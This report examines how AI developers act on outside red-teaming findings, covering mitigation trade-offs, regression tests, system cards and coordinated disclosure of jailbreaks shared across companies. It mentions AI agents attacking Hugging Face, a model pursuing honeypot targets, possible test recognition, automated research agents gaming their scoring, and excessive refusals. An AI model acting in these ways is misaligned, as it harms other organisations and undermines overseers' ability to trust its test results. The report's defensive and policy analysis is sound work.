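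The developers proposed or made other changes, but they often withheld the details when the model was publicly available, and they had no standard way to report improvements. This often made it hard to tell whether they had dealt with a risk adequately. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour.

Feffer and colleagues suggest a reason for the lack of stronger action. Conflicting interests may keep internal teams from ever recommending that a release be blocked. External teams are more likely to recommend it but often lack the power to block one. The cases came from public reports and news stories, though, so the sample would miss a model that a company quietly abandoned after bad results.

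Developers have since shown that they will sometimes delay their models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company delayed parts of the development and release of GPT-6 Astra, a model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and held back certain larger training runs for longer. It released Astra in early September, after strengthening the model's safeguards.

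The delay had real downsides, but it is weak evidence that outside testers have much power. OpenAI was responding to its own assessment of Astra's abilities and to an attack that had already harmed another company. It also decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. A bounty hunter who reports a serious jailbreak two days before a launch has much less influence.

Feffer and colleagues list questions for anyone running a red-teaming exercise, including who is responsible for carrying out a mitigation, how they will judge whether it works, and what will hold them accountable. A developer could answer these three before testing starts and share the answers with the testers.

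### Choosing what to change

The owner of a finding can usually choose among several changes. The speeds in this table are rough estimates that leave out the time spent deciding.

| Change | Speed | Reach | Side effects | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Hours | People who read it | Moves responsibility to users | Users never see the warning |
| System prompt | Hours to days | One product | May conflict with other instructions | An attacker talks the model out of it |
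| Filter | Days to weeks | Every product that uses it | Blocks legitimate requests, adds cost | Misses rewordings and other languages |
| Fine-tuning | Days to weeks | The new version of the model | Excessive refusals, lost abilities | The model learns only the reported wording |
| Retraining | Months | Products built on the new model | High cost, unrelated new flaws | The cause is still in the data |
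| Withdrawn feature | Hours | Everyone who used it | Users lose its benefits | Another feature has the same weakness |
| Delayed release | Immediate | Everyone waiting for the product | Lost revenue, users stay on an older model | The delay ends before the fix works |

Changes that can be made quickly often reach fewer people. The OLMo judges could revise a model card over a weekend, but the revision didn't help people who never read it. Developers can often combine a fast change with a slower one. The benefits agency could have its chatbot link to the official Spanish page today instead of stating a date, then restore full answers once it has corrected the documents and retested. It shouldn't leave the temporary fix in place for long, because Spanish speakers would get a worse service than everyone else.

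A filter can block many legitimate requests even when its error rate is low. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million requests are malicious, and that a filter catches 95 percent of these but wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest. It blocks 950 malicious requests and 9,990 legitimate ones, so about 91 percent of the requests it blocks are legitimate. That share may be acceptable for a filter that stops instructions for making a nerve agent, but it would be far too high for one that stops swear words.

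OpenAI launched Astra with safeguards that it expected to cause more friction than it ultimately intends, and warned that they could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. It also makes the model more cautious for accounts that it assesses as higher risk. Most users avoid this extra caution, but it could complicate outside testing, because someone who spends a week attacking the safeguards may well be assessed as higher risk and then see refusals that an ordinary user would not.

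Developers need to measure excessive refusals alongside safety, because a model that refuses everything would pass every jailbreak test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety testing, reports both. OpenAI claims a "Pareto improvement" over the two previous generations, meaning that Astra handled harmful requests more safely without becoming less helpful on legitimate ones. The comparison is OpenAI's own, but if a developer published only the safety score, readers couldn't rule out that the improvement came from needless refusals.

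Some findings can be fixed without most of the usual wait. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a repost of an OpenAI update, describes work with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in which outside evaluators and OpenAI's staff found and fixed security vulnerabilities in OpenAI's agents "in real time". Working closely together probably helped, but security vulnerabilities are also easier to fix than a model's learned behavior.

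### From one example to a repeated test

A later change can undo a fix. To catch this, a developer has to turn the finding into a test it can rerun. For the Spanish-deadline flaw, this would take six steps.

1. Define the right behaviour. The chatbot should give the current official deadline, or say that it is unsure and link to the official page.
2. Collect seed prompts, such as the tester's Spanish and English questions.
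3. Write variants that cover other benefits, regional vocabulary, spelling mistakes and follow-up questions. Keep some of them out of training.
4. Build a grader. Here a program can compare the chatbot's date with an official list. Harder judgements need a person or another model.
5. Set a failure rate that blocks a release, and name the person who may override it.
6. Run the test whenever the model, system prompt, documents or filter changes.

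The fifth step is the easiest to leave out, but without it, the test may produce a number that no one is required to act on, even though everyone can see it.

In OpenAI's account of its own process, Ahmad and colleagues say that red-teamers usually record each prompt and output, the type of problem, a risk rating, and their reasons for the rating. OpenAI can then use the prompts as seeds and the ratings to work out what a grader should look for.

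In the clearest example, red-teamers found that GPT-4o sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. This created a risk of fraud, and it was also an error, because the assistant was supposed to use only its preset voices. That rule gave OpenAI a precise standard, and it built mitigations and tests that detect when the output departs from the reference voice. OpenAI also reused the red-teamers' recordings, which contained many voices and accents, to check whether the model's abilities and refusals stayed consistent across speakers.

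Developers don't turn every red-team finding into an automated test. Open-ended red-teaming of DALL-E 3 found gaps involving misleading images, sexual content and self-harm, and OpenAI built automated tests for selected parts of these areas. A company can't automate everything, but a tester whose finding isn't covered by the tests can't be sure that anyone will check for it again.

A poor grader can make a test misleading. Suppose 2 percent of the chatbot's answers are wrong, and the grader catches 90 percent of the wrong answers but also flags 3 percent of the right ones. It will report a failure rate of about 4.7 percent, and more than 60 percent of the answers it flags will be correct. If engineers then halve the true failure rate, the reported rate falls only to about 3.9 percent, so the improvement looks much smaller than it is. A person should therefore check a sample of the grader's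 decisions each time the test runs.

OpenAI can also build a test from an incident. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which the attack had happened and added "honeypots", tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, pursued these targets in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI later added a warning to the system card that the lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, partly because it may recognise that it is being tested.

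### How tests lose their value

A test can go stale simply because the facts it checks change. If the agency moves a deadline and nobody updates the official list in the grader, the test will mark last year's date correct and the new one wrong.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI retired two older prompt-injection tests because recent models passed nearly every case. It had also introduced harder tests of unsafe requests, drawn from real conversations, after its standard ones became too easy. Retiring a test saves money and keeps attention on harder problems, but the developer may then miss an old failure that returns. Developers could check for such failures at very little cost by running a small random sample of the retired prompts on each new model.

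A set of known attacks can exaggerate progress. Two models might each resist 90 percent of attacks, with the attacks that beat one no more likely than others to beat the other. If a developer tests both only on attacks that beat the old model, the old model will score zero and the new one about 90 percent, although they are equally robust. Astra's fixed jailbreak test has some of this problem, because OpenAI had attacker models write the prompts to beat its earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that this lowers the earlier models' scores. It took half the prompts from an attacker model whose output it had not used in training. Those prompts show whether Astra learned to resist more than known attacks, but they don't make the comparison with older models fair.

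Average scores can hide the risk from persistent attackers. OpenAI reports that resistance to instructions planted in outside material rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent. If attempts were independent, a model's chance of resisting 100 in a row would rise from about 2 percent to about 81 percent. Even at the new rate, though, its chance of resisting 1,000 in a row would be only 12 percent. OpenAI partly addresses this in a separate jailbreak test, which a model passes only if it resists every attempt the attacker is allowed.

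Developers also change their policies, graders and datasets, so OpenAI warns against comparing new scores with those in earlier system cards. Running the old and new models on the same test is a better way to find out whether a particular flaw has returned.

### Automated researchers and the cost of a fix

Much of the delay in fixing a model is the time researchers need to devise a method, train the model, and check the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do this work. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog carries the same study under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

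The study covered ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy, jailbreaks, deception and hallucination, and used a small open model for each. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up. Once another model had approved the code, the agent trained that failure's model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result on three to five public tests. The agents could see one another's results but not the test questions.

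For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that left any test at or below its baseline scored zero. This would include a method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third, which an ordinary average would have scored at 53 percent. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

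For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on another test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and human researchers closed 20 percent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the agents. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

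An agent's reasoning still cost far less than a person's work, at about $4 an hour in computing compared with the $150 an hour that the study paid people. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours. The agents' figure excludes the computing needed to train and score the target models.

In another experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had raised the early version's alignment score to 65 percent, close to the 72 percent scored by the version Anthropic released after full safety training. The best dataset contained only about 2,400 examples. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced the 65 percent score, so the true gap between the two versions may be wider.

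If these results hold for commercial models, developers will find it harder to justify ignoring a well-described flaw by saying that a fix would take too much researcher time. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had already reported in *A3* that an agent could fine-tune models to reduce sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak with minimal human help.

However, the study starts at a stage that most outside findings have not yet reached. All ten failures already had several validated public tests, and an agent needs a test to improve against. When the agents worked on a single test, their fixes did not generalise. A tester's fifty Spanish questions would probably be too narrow on their own, so someone would first have to build several different tests of the same flaw. Chen and colleagues suggest developing software that turns a few transcripts of a new failure into a realistic test,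 which a developer would need to use these agents on outside reports.

Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the fixes survive extensive further training, or whether the methods damaged abilities outside the three areas they measured. A fix for jailbreaks could have made medical advice in Hausa worse without anyone noticing. They caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. None of these attempts became a reported method, but a developer that uses agents to develop fixes will still need people to check the agents' work.

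### What a system card reveals about follow-up

An outside tester who wants to know whether a developer fixed a particular flaw will often check the next system card first. Ideally, the card would list each significant external finding, the developer's response, and the result of a retest.

Astra's card is somewhat reassuring. OpenAI reports running regression tests, which repeat old attacks on a new version, to make sure that Astra resists jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. It also describes a programme of internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation. These measures should cover a finding such as the UK AI Security Institute's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that this jailbreak drew out prohibited answers to every malicious cyber query that OpenAI supplied.

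But a general assurance that old jailbreaks no longer work doesn't let testers check whether their own still do. OpenAI publishes refusal rates for a fixed jailbreak test, but attacker models wrote the prompts, so the rates don't show how Astra handles the attacks that outsiders reported. The test also leaves out the filters that protect the public product. That makes it useful for judging the model itself, but if OpenAI blocked a tester's jailbreak with a filter, the score wouldn't show it.

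OpenAI's response to METR's review of gpt-oss-120b is a better example, because METR published a table listing each recommendation and what OpenAI did about it. A system card could include a similar table with four columns: a reference number for the finding, a short description, the change made, and the attack's success rate before and after the change. For dangerous jailbreaks, the description could be as vague as "role-play attack on biological safeguards", and the tester could still identify the finding by its number.

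Developers might object that such a table would advertise their failures and show attackers which defences are weak. The risk of helping attackers justifies leaving out flaws that can still be exploited. The worry about advertising failures is probably the stronger motive, and a developer could ease it by including the findings it rejected, with reasons, so that readers do not take a long list as a sign of an unsafe model.

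### Duties to respond

Laws on AI testing mostly concern what developers must test and what they must tell the authorities, rather than whether they must respond to people who test their products uninvited. For example, the 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, directed agencies to write guidelines to help developers carry out red-teaming.

The EU's AI Act requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially, reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to regulators. An outside finding that revealed a large enough risk could trigger these duties. A developer that ignored such a finding might have to explain itself to a regulator, but these duties do not give the tester a right to a reply.

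The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer, since from December 2027 it is due to require makers of digital products to fix vulnerabilities without delay and have a policy for coordinated disclosure. It concerns weaknesses that attackers can exploit, so it would do little for the person who found the wrong Spanish deadline.

A modest legal duty could fill part of this gap. Developers above a certain size would have to acknowledge any report that meets basic standards, decide what to do about it within a fixed period, and briefly explain the decision to the tester. They could still decide against a fix. The main danger is that people would use AI to generate thousands of plausible reports that a company would have to answer. The duty would therefore have to let developers send one reply to a group of duplicates and close reports that lack the evidence needed to check them.

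## Flaws shared by several developers

A transferable flaw is one that the same method exposes in the models of several developers. A legal duty to answer testers would bind only the company that received the report, so nobody would have to tell other companies whose models may have the same flaw.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes outsiders' vulnerability reports to software companies, has handled two jailbreaks that affected several developers. According to CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), one worked on eight AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and the other worked on seven of them. Both needed almost exactly the same wording on every service.

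### Why one attack works on many models

CERT/CC took the similar wording as a sign of a systemic weakness, but it did not establish what the services had in common. In cases like this, the services may share a base model. A company can download an open-weight model, fine-tune it for customer service and sell the result, which will still have any of the original model's weaknesses that fine-tuning did not fix.

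Developers that train their own models still use much of the same public web data. If outdated Spanish pages about a benefit outnumber current ones, chatbots from several developers may give the same wrong deadline. Training methods also overlap. Developers commonly teach a model to refuse harmful requests by showing it examples of them, and if their examples omit the same kinds of request, their models may all fail to refuse those kinds.

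Who has to fix a shared flaw depends on its cause. If the flaw comes from a shared base model, that model's developer can release a better version, but each company that built on the old one still has to adopt it. If the flaw comes from common data or methods, every developer has to fix its own model.

A jailbreak remains useful to attackers until every affected company has fixed it, because they can switch to any model that is still vulnerable. If eight companies hear about a jailbreak that produces nerve-agent instructions, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of fixing it, the probability that all eight fix it is 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent. When several companies' models give users a wrong deadline, by contrast, each company that corrects the error protects its own users whatever the others do.

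Testers often report a flaw to only one company. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny, who works on threat analysis there, explains that someone who finds a problem in one system isn't checking whether other vendors share it. When researchers did know that a flaw affected several developers, they repeatedly asked Longpre and colleagues, who built FLARE-AI, where to report it, and the answer was often to fill in a separate form for each developer.

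### How software security coordinates a fix

Software security researchers have practiced coordinated disclosure for about 30 years. They report a vulnerability privately and give companies time to fix it before it becomes public. A researcher might, for example, find a bug in an image-processing library that forty companies have built into their products.

1. Report. The researcher tells the library's maintainers, or a coordinator such as CERT/CC if the maintainers don't answer.
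2. Validation. Someone reproduces the bug and works out which versions contain it.
3. Notice. The coordinator identifies the companies that use those versions and warns them privately.
4. Secrecy. Everyone who knows about the bug agrees to keep quiet until a set date, so that attackers don't learn of it before users can protect themselves.
5. Fixes. The maintainers write a patch, and the companies test it and prepare updates.
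6. Publication. The coordinator and the companies announce the bug together, usually with a CVE number that customers can use to check whether they have the fix.

Two works by CERT/CC staff cover coordinated vulnerability disclosure. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) covers the practice in general, and *Designing Vultron* (Householder, 2022) develops a formal protocol for cases that involve several parties.

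The same timing can work for an AI model when only one company is involved. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) cites researchers who found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT, told OpenAI privately, and waited the standard 90 days before publishing.

### Where the process strains for AI

Notifying developers of a shared flaw requires knowing which of them are affected. Cattell and colleagues explain that in software, a standard naming scheme helps organisations check quickly whether a vulnerability affects their products. A jailbreak can't be looked up this way, so someone has to try it on each model and may risk a ban each time.

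Companies that a coordinator contacts later have less time to respond before publication. CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March, and X on 8 April. It published on 25 April, so the first five companies had 50 days and X had 17. CERT/CC also listed Microsoft's Copilot as affected, but its published list of notified companies did not include Microsoft.

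When several companies build products on the same model, more companies need to be told about a flaw, and it becomes harder to keep secret. If each company that knows about a flaw has an independent 2 percent chance of leaking it, eight companies will keep the secret with a probability of about 85 percent. With fifty companies, the probability falls to 36 percent. A coordinator could reduce this risk by telling the model developers first and the companies that build on their models only once a filter or new version is ready to install, but those companies' users would remain exposed for longer.

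A software flaw is usually kept secret until it is patched, but an AI developer may only be able to make a jailbreak work less often. It is therefore better to set a fixed date for ending secrecy about a jailbreak than to wait for a complete fix, which may never come.

In the 2025 case, readers of CERT/CC's note could not tell which companies had fixed what. CERT/CC wrote that various companies had given statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks. Yet it marked six of the seven companies on its list as having sent no statement and gave their status as "unknown". CERT/CC last revised the note four days after publishing it, so it would not reflect anything the companies did later.

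DeepSeek was the only company with a published statement. It called the attack a traditional jailbreak rather than a vulnerability in the system's architecture, and said the supposed internal details in the example were hallucinations. DeepSeek was listed as "not affected" by the first jailbreak, even though CERT/CC had named its service among those on which the jailbreak worked. DeepSeek may have been right about the architecture, but its users could still have obtained content that its safeguards should have blocked.

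CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own but thought that their systemic nature increased the risk. This distinction is reasonable, and a company looking only at its own service could easily miss it. Severity is also hard to judge from a demonstration. CSET's *Securing AI* points out that published attacks on machine-learning systems tend to ignore practical obstacles, such as how the attacker would get access, and recommends that disclosures make more effort to include working exploits. A working exploit would settle some disputes about severity, but for a jailbreak it would also give attackers what they need.

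### A coordination centre for AI

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, the 2025 paper that called for broader disclosure programmes, also proposed a coordination centre for AI flaws. The centre would receive standardised reports and route them to the organisations that need to know, so testers would not have to find those organisations themselves.

A centre could also save developers a lot of work. Suppose the 200 weekly reports in the earlier example, of which 20 are valid and new, all concern the same eight developers. If testers sent every report to all eight, the developers would spend 800 hours a week reviewing them at 30 minutes each. A centre could review the reports once, in 100 hours, and forward the 20 valid new ones, which would take the developers another 80 hours in total. This works only if the developers trust the centre's reviewers, and each developer would still have to test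 its own model.

FLARE-AI provides part of what such a centre would do. A tester fills in one form and chooses who should get the report. If the tester names a model, the software can automatically add the relevant developers, coordinators and databases as recipients. The tester can also send the report to CERT/CC, whose experts review it and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it with the affected companies. McIlvenny says they can also issue CVE numbers and public notes.

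CERT/CC's experience suggests that handling AI vulnerabilities requires adjusting existing practice more than building a separate system. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* began as a list of problems with internet-connected devices, and its staff later recognised that many of these problems also applied to AI. In 2024, Householder and other CERT/CC staff published a report on lessons from their work on AI disclosures. Longpre and colleagues cite the report as a sign that software coordinators have begun to bring AI vulnerabilities into their usual workflows, but they think AI researchers still use these coordinators too little. Many of the researchers they spoke to had barely heard of the coordinators.

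### Appeals against a developer's decision

Routing a report to the right company doesn't help if the company wrongly rejects it. Cattell and colleagues point out that a software researcher in this position can only argue the case publicly. They consider this a poor way to settle claims about AI, because a damning set of examples may be biased and the company may hold the only data that could reveal the bias.

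The coordinated flaw disclosure framework adds an appeal process. A tester submits inputs and outputs that seem to violate the developer's model card, as at the OLMo event. The developer may reject the report because the examples don't support the claim, because the behaviour is intended or out of scope, or because the statistics are weak. The tester can appeal any of these rejections to an independent panel.

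The panel can ask the developer for data, and the two can decide together whether the tester may see it. For example, a developer might reply that its chatbot gets almost all Spanish deadlines right and that the tester picked unusual cases. The panel could check this against private conversation logs without releasing them. If the logs didn't support the developer's claim, the panel could recognise the flaw, and the developer would have to start work on a mitigation.

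A narrow model card would not always protect the developer, because Cattell and colleagues would also count uses that become common, even if the developer never intended them. The share of users is one possible measure of how common a use is. When a report falls outside the card but concerns such a use, the panel can suggest changing the card, advise on a temporary mitigation, or decide that the harm warrants publication anyway.

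The framework suits a dispute with one developer better than a flaw that transfers between models. Because each decision depends on the model's card, a panel could accept a jailbreak report against one company and reject the same report against another that promised less. Cattell and colleagues regard this as correct, since a base model meant for further development has a different purpose from a finished chatbot. But a company that builds on the base model still needs the warning. A coordinator should therefore send a report to everyone whose model shows the behaviour, and decide afterwards whether it violates each model's card.

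Cattell and colleagues expect testers and developers to settle most cases themselves, so the panel's workload should be light. This may be too optimistic, because vendors often exclude model behaviour from their disclosure programmes. In AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, Cattell acknowledged that the process was mostly untested, and the OLMo event tested only parts of it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which large developers exchange findings, offers another way to pass on a flaw.

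| Arrangement | Who receives reports | Who decides on severity | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE-AI | Organisations the tester selects | Each recipient | The tester, unless an agreement forbids it |
| CERT/CC | CERT/CC, then the companies it contacts | CERT/CC for its own notes; companies can disagree | CERT/CC, the tester and the companies |
| Coordinated flaw disclosure (proposal) | The developer, then a panel on appeal | The developer, subject to the panel | The panel can recommend publication |
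| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | No public rule | Members exchange details in confidence |

### What developers and governments share in 2026

The Frontier Model Forum's six members in June 2026 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to testimony by its executive director, Meserole (2026). In March 2025, all its members at the time signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this helped them make their models safer.

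This is encouraging, because Longpre and colleagues had found little evidence that developers share outside reports with competitors. But the Forum gives neither the number of jailbreaks nor an example of a resulting fix, so outsiders can't tell how much the agreement has changed. It also focuses on threats to public safety and security, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, so a wrong Spanish deadline probably wouldn't qualify.

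The Forum's membership also limits sharing. Five of the eight companies whose services CERT/CC listed in 2025 belong to the Forum, but DeepSeek, Mistral and X do not. Even if the members had shared everything, an attacker could still have tried the other three services. The Forum plans to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

Public databases reach more people but do less to coordinate fixes. Cattell and colleagues noted in 2024 that neither the AI Incident Database nor the AI Vulnerability Database, which has concentrated on open models, offered coordinated disclosure or a way for developers to reply. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that eight had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but these two databases did not. A developer can learn about a flaw from such a database only if it checks there, and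 the flaw may already be public.

The US government supports some coordination through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, which sponsors CERT/CC. In June 2026, President Trump also ordered agencies to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with companies that volunteer. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the clearinghouse is to find and validate software vulnerabilities and help distribute patches. The order does not mention jailbreaks or wrong answers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* listed the clearinghouse's operation among the unresolved questions.

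Government institutes also test models and pass their findings to the developers, as the UK AI Security Institute did with its universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5. It is unclear whether the institute tried that jailbreak on other companies' models or warned those companies. An institute that tests several developers' models is well placed to do both if its agreements with them allow it.

Mandatory incident reporting would not necessarily fill this gap. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response*, describes such reporting as typically running one way, from industry to an authority, after an incident. A developer could comply without any other developer learning what had gone wrong.

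Figures on outcomes are scarce. The security company Mindgard publishes a running count of its own reports, *Disclosures*, which lists 156 vulnerabilities sent to 24 vendors since mid-2025. The vendors accepted 132 of these and patched 98, or 63 percent of the total. The count includes vulnerabilities in the software that runs AI models, which are generally easier to patch than a model's behaviour. It doesn't show how often a report about one vendor's product helped another vendor.

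### Risks of sharing and publishing

A central store of unfixed jailbreaks would be an attractive target for theft. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and FLARE-AI avoids keeping one by letting testers generate and send a report without saving a copy on its servers. This removes one target, but every recipient still has a copy, and FLARE-AI can't follow up on who has fixed the flaw. A coordinator could keep a record of each company's progress that omits the most dangerous prompts, which companies need only while they are working on a fix.

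Competitors may also keep findings to themselves, because a company gains little from helping a rival and may worry about competition law. The Frontier Model Forum built its sharing system to protect members' intellectual property and comply with antitrust rules, and the exchanges its members have reported are some evidence that this can work. Frontier Model Forum (2026) still called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing, which suggests that companies remain cautious.

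Testers can bypass a reluctant developer by reporting a flaw to every affected company at once, unless they have signed a non-disclosure agreement, as testers in the biological jailbreak programmes do. A developer that demands secrecy should be responsible for warning other developers within a fixed time.

Publication can clearly help attackers while a jailbreak still works, but secrecy without an end date makes it easy for a company to put off a fix. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2010 study of software vendors by Arora and others, which found that disclosure greatly accelerated the release of patches. AI developers might respond less strongly, because they may have no complete patch to release. The 2025 case gives little sign that publication forces companies to explain themselves, since most of those listed still had no public statement four days later.

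A coordinator can keep some pressure on developers without publishing a working attack. On the agreed date, it can disclose that the flaw exists, which companies it told and when, and what each one did. CERT/CC's note came close to this. It described both jailbreaks only in general terms and showed DeepSeek's reply beside the other companies' blank entries. Retest results for each service would have made the note more useful, because readers would not have had to rely on the companies' statements to know which had fixed the problem.
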